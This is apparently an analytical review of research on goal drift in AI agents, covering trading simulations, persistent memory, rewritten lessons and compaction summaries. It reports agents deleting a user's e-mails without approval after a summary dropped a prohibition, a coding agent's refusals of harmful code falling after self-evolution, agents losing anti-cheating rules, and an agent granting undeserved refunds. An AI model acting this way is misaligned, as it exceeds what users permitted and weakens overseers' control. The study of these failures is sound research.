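Training the model on its own transcripts changes its weights. Suppose the program erases everything between the 1,000 applications, and the developer trains a new version to reproduce the share of invitations in the transcripts. Until that training, the share can vary around 60%, but the agent's chance of inviting an applicant stays the same. If the agent happens to invite 615 applicants, its successor starts with a chance of 61.5%, and the share it invites from the next thousand varies around that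 figure. One round typically moves the chance by a percentage point or two. If the developer repeats the process, the typical distance from 60% grows to about five points after ten rounds and fifteen after a hundred.

The developer decides to train the model each time, but she doesn't choose the behavior it ends up with. If she uses only transcripts that a manager has approved, the manager's preferences will steer the change. The change may then be closer to learning towards a target than to drift, at least if the manager's standards stay the same.

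### Understanding and reflection

Participants in a human routine recognize it as a routine and can think about how it is going, but an AI agent may do neither. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks but has no autonomous agency or purposes of its own. Routine dynamics, by contrast, treats routines as the product of people's effort. Feldman and colleagues cite the view that even serving fast food and buying stamps take some effort to do successfully. By this standard, an agent may have no ostensive aspect, at least if that means an idea of the routine.

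The best reply is that the argument for drift doesn't require the full theory of routines, only something that performances change and that guides later performances. The simulated routines in earlier research drifted without any understanding, as does the urn. If a note reading "certificates matter less than experience" changes whom the agent invites, it does so whether or not the agent understands the note as a personnel officer would.

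On this reply, the analogy is stronger for the gradual accumulation of small departures than for the changes Feldman observed. Feldman explained the housing department's changes by what people wanted from their work, and striving in particular depends on ideals. An agent can write that too many weak candidates reached the interview and adjust its rule, which looks like repairing a routine, but we can't infer from this that it has ideals. If agents do lack reflection, their drift may also be more haphazard, since they would be less likely to notice that a series of reasonable notes had produced a routine nobody wanted.

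### One model in every role

The people in a routine often have different interests and different versions of the routine. Safavi's *The Role of Multiple Ostensive Aspects in Practicing Change and Stabilizing Routines* describes a merged organization in which different pressures created several ostensive aspects of a routine. A group of agents may have no such differences. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025), a paper on how language models can divide up their work, points out that all the agents in a group may be instances of one model with the same weights.

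Canhui Liu calls the result "pseudo-diversity", where agents seem to deliberate but share the same errors. In the simulations, a single agent was more efficient than a group debating in ordinary language. The runs with real models didn't include a debating committee, so this conclusion rests on the simulations' assumptions. It is still plausible that five copies of a model with the same prompt and documents will disagree less usefully than two different models with separate evidence.

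The objection is right that such a group lacks much of what makes human routines political, and Nelson and Winter's truce can hardly explain why its routine stays stable. But negotiation can prevent drift as well as cause it. If a screening agent begins to accept weaker applicants, a department head who has to work with the new recruits might object, while a reviewing agent with the same weights may readily accept the screening agent's reasons. Using one model in every role may therefore reduce the variety of departures from the routine but make it easier for a departure to persist.

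Agents with the same weights can also differ in what they have read. An agent that has seen only the applications may handle an applicant differently from one that has seen complaints from interviewers. Whether this difference is enough to make their joint work an organizational routine is partly a matter of definition, but the answer doesn't affect whether the work can drift.

### Changed inputs and new models

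The last objection is that when an agent's behaviour changes, the cause is usually outside the agent. A recession may have brought in better applicants, or the provider may have replaced the model, which is like replacing a department's entire staff overnight and giving the newcomers the same handbook. A change with either cause would not be endogenous.

Researchers can separate these causes from drift much more easily with agents than in a human organization. Canhui Liu notes that people can copy and reset agents with few social consequences. A researcher could save January's applications and give them to the agent again in June, once with its accumulated notes and once with an empty file. If the agent decides as it did in January only when the file is empty, the notes explain the change. A personnel officer can't forget the last five months and screen the same people again. Because the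 program draws words at random, the researcher would have to repeat each test many times.

The researcher could also start a hundred copies with the same prompt, weights and applications, let each keep its own notes, and compare how they drift. Organizations rarely allow such a comparison between separate groups. As with human groups, divergence would be more informative than drift in the same direction, because a tendency in the shared weights could lead every copy to write similar notes without any outside pressure.

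Such a comparison requires the researcher to use the same weights throughout. If the provider updates the model halfway through, all hundred copies may change at once, and the old model's notes may affect the new one differently.

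## Drift within a single run of an AI agent

During a run, an agent's weights and system prompt stay the same while the record of its work grows. If the agent gradually departs from the goal in its prompt, the cause may be outside pressure, such as e-mails that argue for a different goal. The prompt may also lose influence because so much other text now follows it. Or the model may be copying its own earlier steps, so that each departure makes the next one more likely.

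Researchers call all of these "goal drift", but only copying closely resembles a routine whose performances alter its pattern. Pressure is an outside cause, and a fading prompt would have the same effect whatever the agent had done before.

### Early results from long conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might ask for joyful replies and the other for replies in French. To test the chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's last message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by how likely it was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's.

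Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from the attention mechanism, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight when the model chooses the next word. In a smaller model of the same family, the weight on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but fell sharply from one round to the next. This was only a hypothesis, since they had observed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together. Declining attention would also not fully explain the result, because the chatbot not only lost an old behaviour but gained a new one, which it could have got only from the conversation. These models are now several generations old.

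### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test in which an agent's purchases reveal its goal. The agent manages shares for an invented fund, Apex Capital. Its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, it receives a budget, growth forecasts and some news, and it can use tools to look up emissions and trade shares. The fast-growing shares have high emissions, so the agent can't pursue both goals at once.

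In one setting, the agent receives messages over 30 quarters that pressure it to depart from its goal. News articles report that rival funds are doing better with a different strategy, stakeholders complain, and employees ask for help with unrelated technical problems. Once the agent starts buying the wrong shares, other articles praise the fund's new direction. No message explicitly tells the agent to change its goal. The researchers found that appeals to help others, such as pension funds that need higher returns, worked better than blunt demands.

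Arike and colleagues measured what fraction of its available money the agent invested in shares that matched its goal. The drift score was the fraction without pressure minus the fraction under pressure, so 80% without pressure and 60% with it gave a score of 0.2. They counted any negative difference as zero and averaged 20 comparisons, so chance differences between runs could only raise the average.

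They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply told the agent to minimize emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When it told the agent to maximize profits, Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. A stronger prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

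However, the comparison runs always used the stronger prompt. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect how the agents understood a vaguer instruction from the start, which would be a gap between rule and practice rather than drift. To the extent that the agents did drift, the messages are the obvious cause. This setting therefore provides little evidence of endogenous change.

### Returning to an earlier goal

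A second setting comes closer. The prompt made low emissions the agent's real goal but told it to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion. The researchers set this to happen after 2 to 64 quarters, and the agent had to notice it by checking the fund's value. They then scored the next ten quarters and separately measured how much of the portfolio remained in high-emission shares that the agent should have sold.

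The longer an agent had pursued profits, the more it drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without hostile messages. Sonnet's purchases followed the goal in all 240 runs, and it only occasionally failed to sell old shares, even after 64 quarters and roughly 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones.

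Arike and colleagues then investigated why the old behaviour persisted. They replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Agents that received hostile messages nearly always drifted much less after this filler than after a real first phase, so the length of the text explains little of the original result.

In another test, they emptied the agent's context after the first phase but kept its weights, prompt and shares the same. Its drift no longer rose noticeably with the length of that phase. This is good evidence that the drift came from the record of earlier work in the context.

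Showing that the agents were copying is harder. The researchers replaced everything an agent had written in the first phase with a meaningless sentence, and found that more of these sentences led to higher drift scores. But an agent that repeats nonsense and buys nothing also gets a high score, so this test measures a breakdown rather than the pursuit of another goal. The models that drifted most in this test tended to be those that drifted most in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

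Even if the agents were copying themselves, their behaviour doesn't fully meet the conditions for endogenous drift. They had pursued profits in the first phase because the prompt told them to, so the record contained no small departures for later ones to build on. The agents kept to an earlier way of working for longer than they should have, like the card players whom Egidi and Narduzzo trained on one kind of hand and who kept playing that way when the hands changed.

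Copying can also prevent drift. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents with the stronger prompt resisted hostile messages partly by repeating their first, correct responses. If so, copying would preserve good and bad patterns alike, much as procedural memory does in people.

### Continuing a weaker agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reasoning versions work through a problem in writing before acting. They also included GPT-4o-mini for comparison with the earlier study. They strengthened the prompt by explicitly telling the agent to reconsider the shares it already held as well as its new budget.

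They also changed the score to describe the portfolio in a single quarter. If all the money is invested, the score is the fraction of it in the wrong companies. Unlike a cumulative score, this one can return to zero when an agent corrects itself.

When exposed to hostile messages, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards low emissions, and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters under the same prompt. Qwen and the standard Gemini generally moved further from the profit goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the profit goal.

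This separates the possible causes better than the original pressure test did. Qwen and Gemini had gone through 30 quarters of similar pressure, and built up a record of the same length, without drifting. Neither the pressure nor the length of the record seems enough to explain why they drifted after taking over, so what they inherited must have made a difference.

The models that took over inherited both GPT-4o-mini's messages and its shares, though. This matters most in a further test, where GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions for 32 quarters as instructed and then failed to switch fully to profits. When newer models took over ten quarters later, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero. Most of the others spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares, so they corrected part of the practice without undoing its results. Qwen's and Gemini's choices in the pressure test are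 stronger evidence of copying, because those models made the portfolio worse themselves.

The handover is a little like a new employee learning a job from her predecessor's files. She did not set the bad example in those files, but it is part of the history of the office's routine. The same is true of a chain of agents. However, the first agent here drifted under deliberate pressure, and all the pressure-test handovers used a single run of GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that a departure can persist and even grow after a handover, but not that one would arise and spread without deliberate pressure.

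Menon and colleagues also had agents continue from their own record. An agent pursued profits for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen and the standard Claude consistently kept maximizing profits. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" The test shows that a model's own past actions can outweigh its current instructions, although this wasn't drift in the ordinary sense because the prompt changed. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, with little gradual movement between them.

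### Obedience as a predictor

Developers try to teach models an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over a user's message. One might expect a model that respects this hierarchy to resist drift too. To test this, Menon and colleagues told the agent in the system prompt to maximize profits and then, in a user message, to minimize emissions, with no other pressure. The table compares the results with those of two earlier tests.

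| Model | Continuing GPT-4o-mini's drifted run | Switching when the prompt was reversed | Obeying the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually knew the goal, pursued it poorly | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Took up the drift | Yes | Rarely |
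| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually knew the goal, pursued it poorly | Usually | More often than the standard version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Drifted to some extent | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Took up the drift | No | More often than all but the GPT models |

The mismatch is clearest for Qwen, which was among the most obedient models in the direct test but also among the most likely to drift. The Gemini models nearly always gave way to the user but switched reliably when the prompt changed. With only seven models, two of which did well at everything, we can't estimate a correlation with much confidence. Still, the result makes sense if the two tests measure different things. A model can easily recognize a user's contrary instruction as a conflict, but a record of bad purchases contains no instruction.

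Drift also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency department and had instructions to put insured patients first, however ill the others were. Reports of deaths and bad publicity pushed them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had been under this pressure, only Qwen still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Goal drift need not be bad, since many people would prefer the agent that drifted in this case.

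### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of copying from the effect of length more cleanly, in a much simpler task. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

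Such failures can happen even if a model stays equally reliable throughout a run. With a constant 1% chance of error at each step, it has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found that the chance of error at each step also rose as the run went on.

To find out why, they wrote artificial histories of each model's earlier answers, with different proportions of mistakes, and compared its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Even after a history with no mistakes, models were less accurate than at the beginning, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of mistakes rose. Larger models lost less accuracy because of length, but past mistakes still affected them.

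This is the best evidence that the content of a record can change a model's later performance independently of the record's length. It involved no rival goal or hostile message. In an ordinary run, where the model makes the mistakes itself, each mistake would raise the chance of another, and this is close to endogenous drift. But in the tests, the researchers inserted the mistakes into the histories, and the model became less accurate rather than adopting another way of doing the job.

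Models that reasoned in writing were not affected by earlier mistakes in this task. Reasoning helped less consistently in the trading simulation. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it may inherit a portfolio along with pages of plausible arguments for keeping it.

### Whether departure keeps growing

The trading results suggest that an agent drifts more when it has a longer record of contrary actions. In Arike and colleagues' study, drift rose with the length of the first phase, and most of the newer models drifted more after taking over from a first phase of 32 quarters than from one of 16. These comparisons do not show what would happen if a run continued indefinitely.

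In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually levels off. They measured the difference between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for keeping to the goal. In one task, small open models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns, while messages increasingly pressed them to be casual. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The difference fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminders of the goal reduced it by 6% to 12% on average.

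To explain this, Dongre and colleagues propose a restoring force that pulls a model back after a large departure. Their evidence is that a high value at one turn was usually followed by a lower one at the next. But the same would happen if each turn varied independently around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. A graph of the change against the current value would then have a slope of −1, and the current value would explain half of the variation in the change. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, they report a slope of −1.05, with the current value explaining 49% of the variation.

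Their results therefore fit a simpler account, in which the model varies around a constant level and doesn't drift. The conversations were also short. The reference model read the same growing conversation, so the measure would not detect a departure from the goal that both models shared.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer records, from 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that would normally reply that it has no preferences might now choose Python. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. Each answer received a score from 0 to 3 for how closely it fitted the usual assistant manner. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower than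 after filler.

The change often appeared by the first measurement, then persisted without steadily growing. It did not reliably disappear when the program compressed older parts of the context into a summary. The filler rules out length alone as the explanation, but shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the original session did. The models seem to have been responding to coding work in general rather than to the events of one session, so this is weak evidence of a pattern that develops through its own history. The researchers measured the models' manner, not their goals. A brief reminder with an example restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

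Average performance can decline gradually even when no single run does. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a useless loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the context was. If one run in five collapses at a random time, the average will decline smoothly, so researchers need to look at individual runs to tell drift from sudden failure.

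### Several agents in one run

When several agents work together, each one's output becomes part of what the others read. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall task. They cite March and Simon's *Organizations* for the idea that work proceeds through such subgoals. In one example, a verifier does its job of checking answers so strictly that it keeps rejecting good ones, and the searching agents keep revising their work. This can turn a success into a failure.

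A single agent can make a similar mistake. In another of their examples, an agent looking for information about an actress identified her in its first search, then searched three more times for the same film instead of moving on.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate steering agent to monitor the work and intervene when it went off course. Across seven question-answering tests, the trained steering agent raised a single agent's performance by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task, while an untrained one raised it by 1.84 points. In a group of five specialized agents, the trained version added 5.34 points, but the untrained one made the results worse. A supervisor that is poor at recognizing when work has gone wrong may therefore cause more errors than it corrects.

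These gains don't show how much of the trouble was endogenous drift. If a verifier is too strict from the first answer it sees, steering could improve its work without reversing any change. A direct test would give the verifier the same answer at the start of a run and again after many rounds of rejection. If it accepted the answer the first time and rejected it later, researchers could replace its record of rejections with filler of the same length to test whether those rejections had made it stricter.

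## Drift across runs through memory and rewritten instructions

Drift that builds up in an agent's context ends with the run unless something saves it for a later run to read. In an agent with persistent memory, this usually happens in four steps:

1. The agent finishes a task, and the program saves a transcript, a summary, a workflow or a lesson from it.
2. When a new task arrives, the program searches the memory for entries about similar tasks and adds them to the context.
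3. The agent does the new task with those entries in its context and may imitate them.
4. The program saves the new result, which later runs may retrieve in turn.

How much changes depends on what happens to the older entries. Some programs only add finished tasks as examples, so the old ones remain available, while others let the agent edit its notes. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, describes tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting files that persist across conversations. An agent may also rewrite the prompt that later runs start from. Or it may hand a summary to a successor that continues the job, or to a subagent that does part of it, and the recipient may have no other information. An agent that overwrites its only copy of a text has no original to return to, so it is closer to staff who copy the last performance than to those who work from a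 checklist.

### Repeating stored examples

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that learn from stored examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent's memory began with 100 or 180 examples, and for each new task the program retrieved the one to four most similar examples. The researchers varied which finished tasks entered the memory. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

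| Rule for adding to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. The agents generally improved as they worked under this rule, but their success rate stayed flat or declined when everything was added.

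Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. To measure the effect of those mistakes, they let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the memory accepted everything, or whatever a language model approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened as the agent completed more tasks. Under the strict rule the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored outputs than with the correct ones.

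This is probably the best evidence that an agent can drift across runs because of its own performances. The model, the tasks and the starting memory were the same, and the harm grew with repetition. It is also evidence that the same process can improve an agent, depending on what the program keeps. The network agent barely changed when its memory accepted everything, so accumulating errors do not always matter. But the measure was success, which could miss gradual changes in how an agent does a job if they don't affect how often it succeeds.

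### Rules that come back after deletion

Many programs store lessons drawn from past tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken lesson could return after it is deleted. Suppose the screening agent has a note that experience can replace a certificate, and invites twenty people on that basis. A manager deletes the note, but the transcripts of the twenty invitations stay in memory. When the agent next looks through them for lessons, it may draw the same conclusion again.

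Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that used each lesson once, discarded it, and kept only the transcripts and outcomes. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks. Agents that discarded lessons did better in all four comparisons. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, an agent using Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. The other three differences ranged from about 3 to 12 percentage points.

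Wang and colleagues also traced which stored lessons were in the agent's context when it produced the material for later lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded less often when it retrieved that lesson. In most of the six settings, a lesson was more likely to be flagged if it had a flagged ancestor. They accept that this does not establish cause, and a lesson could also be flagged because it came up mainly in hard tasks. Their results make a good case against storing lessons in these agents, but a weaker case that errors return through the transcripts.

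A smaller test suggests that incorrect rules may do little immediate damage. On 30 tasks using everyday applications, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without stored rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between incorrect rules and none is about one task.

### Rewriting lessons and instructions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, separated the effect of rewriting from the effect of bad experience. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory, and asked it to turn them into lessons. It could still solve every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

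Since the solutions were correct and identical in both cases, the repeated revision must have caused the decline. The average score also fell in ten repetitions on a larger set of 33 puzzles, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. One explanation the researchers offer is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. The screening agent might first write that experience can replace a certificate for warehouse jobs, and later shorten this to "experience can replace a certificate", which looks like a reasonable summary but no longer limits the rule to warehouse jobs.

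They also gave newer models full control over their own memory for 400 steps:

| Model | Without memory | Highest score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The drops from the highest score look larger than they should, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Two of the models ended up worse than with no memory, one the same and one better.

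Detail can also disappear all at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed an agent that rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes. This loss came from a single rewrite, so it is not drift, but an observer who tested the agent only once a month could easily mistake it for drift.

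Their remedy was to split the notes into separate items. The model proposes new items or changes to existing ones, and an ordinary program merges these into the list, so no single step can erase the rest. This improved results in their tests, but it only protects the notes from being lost and doesn't ensure that they are correct. In the later study by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, which used the same set of application tasks, the itemized method with Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% when the agent had correct solutions to learn from and 65% when it didn't, compared with 66% with no memory.

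### Safety behaviour after ordinary work

An agent can also change in ways that would not show up in its everyday tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of software repairs and summarized the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand and 54.4% with the summaries in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

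The change may not be entirely endogenous, even though the summaries came from the agent's own work. The researchers compared the agent with one that had an empty memory, so, as in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, some of the change may come from having any coding text in the context, regardless of what this agent had learned.

Another of their experiments followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its answers to a set of test questions stayed safe until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. This is more like the trial and error that Levitt and March described in organizations than slow drift, since one rewarded incident seems to explain most of the change.

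Stored workflows can have similar side effects. Shao and colleagues let a program improve an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging the workflow only by its success on harmless programming problems. The final workflow produced three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured more complete answers even when the request was harmful, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

### Chains of models

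When one model's text becomes the next model's starting point, small tendencies can add up. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps and ran each chain five times. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous text and the same instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

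They then fitted a line to predict a text's final value from its initial one:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

When the slope *s* is near zero, texts end up much alike wherever they start. In an invented example where *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for difficulty, a text that starts at 5 ends at 9, one that starts at 20 ends at 12, and one that starts at 10 stays there. This unchanged value, *I* / (1 − *s*), is called an attractor.

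Open-ended instructions led to stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Later texts often differed significantly from those after the first step, so testing a model on a single rewrite can miss the cumulative change. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly found that adding languages or models to a translation chain often increased the distortion.

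This kind of change accumulates without an outside event, but the model's fixed tendencies determine its direction. Perez and colleagues studied stories, abstracts and similar texts, so it is unclear how strongly instructions would drift towards an attractor. A precise instruction would probably drift less than a vague one.

### Summaries for successors and subagents

Programs often replace a long context with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model that continues from the summary is in effect a successor. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent complied at first. The compaction summary then left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional e-mails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten e-mails without approval.

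*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A successor can partly reconstruct a missing description from the files already written, but the files contain no trace of a prohibition. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules each time it summarized, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

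*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites a much worse result from the test set that accompanies the e-mail study, where summaries kept an average of only 17% of constraints. The 17% and the 81% come from different constraints and different summarizing programs, so neither is a general rate. Rules in the system prompt are safer than rules in a user's message as long as the program supplies the prompt again after each summary. A subagent with its own prompt may lack that protection.

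The successor may also be a different model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a good set of lessons, then let a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, continue updating them from the same transcripts. The lessons became less useful to all three models that tried to apply them. Even a good memory can therefore get worse, depending on which model edits it next.

### The Agent Drift simulation

The most alarming figure on this subject comes from Rath (2026). *Agent Drift* projects a 42% relative fall in task success for groups of agents that drift, from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath based this projection on 847 simulated workflows and did not measure the fall in deployed agents. The paper sometimes refers to "our data" from enterprise applications, which could lead readers to think Rath observed real firms.

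Rath defines drift by an index that combines 12 measures, including how often agents agree and how often a person has to intervene. He reports that workflows with low scores have more conflicts between agents and more human interventions than workflows with high scores. This comparison is partly circular, because agreement and intervention help determine the score. Rath offers the simulation's parameters on request, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the decline comes from the simulation's assumptions.

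The proposed mechanism is more useful than the numbers. An agent's output returns to it through conversation history or shared memory, so one needlessly long reply can become a precedent for more. Xiong and colleagues measured the same kind of feedback. One of Rath's remedies has agents summarize their history every 50 turns. The simulation projects that this would halve drift, but in the experiments on repeated rewriting, frequent summaries were a cause of the problem.

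### What decides which changes last

In the university housing department, reflection, argument and authority decided which changes lasted. In an agent's memory, much of this selection happens automatically.

Retrieval determines which past performances can influence the next one. An ordinary solution that resembles many new tasks may shape hundreds of them, while a much better one is never retrieved. One of Xiong and colleagues' deletion rules reinforces this by removing records that the program has seldom retrieved lately, so a record can survive merely because it is easy to match.

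Automatic scoring is a crude substitute for reflection. In one program that Wang and colleagues tested, a stored rule earned credit whenever the agent succeeded with the rule in its context, whether or not the rule had helped. Every second round, the program deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules it had tried at least three times. The score also reflects only some people's interests. The customer who got the undeserved refund gave a high rating, but the firm that paid for it had no input into the score, whereas in a human department someone from accounts would probably have complained.

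Developers have authority over what an agent retains, but they mostly exercise it by writing general rules in advance. *Use and Disuse* (2026), for example, prompts the summarizing model to retell older events "one grain coarser" each time but carry established knowledge forward intact. If the model classifies a user's prohibition as part of an old event, the prohibition may gradually disappear, although nobody decided to remove it.

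Summaries can also blur who had the authority to say something. Suppose a manager lets one sick applicant skip a test, and the memory later records only that applicants may skip the test. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, memories lost such limits in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. People lose them too, as when a newcomer learns an exception as the rule, but colleagues who remember the original case can correct her.

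### Limiting drift and what it costs

The most obvious measure is to restore the original instructions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether this is enough. An agent began with a description of itself as careful, and Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers. While the new description was in force, users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent could store these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A judging model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

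(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two-thirds.

The experiment used only five test questions and one family of models. It also had no control in which the same users made the same requests under the original description. Their requests might have produced similar memories without any edit, in which case the remaining shift came from the users. Either way, restoring only the prompt may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

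Erasing the memory as well would remove its influence, along with everything useful in it. In Xiong and colleagues' results, agents that never added to their memory could not accumulate errors, but they did worse than those with strictly selected memories, by 22 percentage points on hospital records, 10 on driving and 3 on network attacks.

Keeping old versions takes much less work. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents a system that stores an agent's character in one text file and its experiences in another, so that a person can track changes to both with standard tools. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of 25 agents that may revise their own identity profiles, keeps each original profile unchanged for comparison. It also records the current profile at fixed intervals, regardless of when the agent revises it. With old versions, a person can compare the tenth version with the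 first, and perhaps find the transcripts that a bad rule influenced. Keeping them doesn't prevent drift, and comparing two texts doesn't show how much a change affects behaviour.

A person or a model can also review each change before it takes effect. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check new lessons on a shopping task, the success rate of an agent that stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. The reviewer's quality matters a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had led to poor results, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% if they judged the results by known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% if a language model judged them. Human reviewers may do better, but they are expensive. If they see one edit at a time, they may also miss the total change, which Tallam regards as the main danger in agents that modify themselves.

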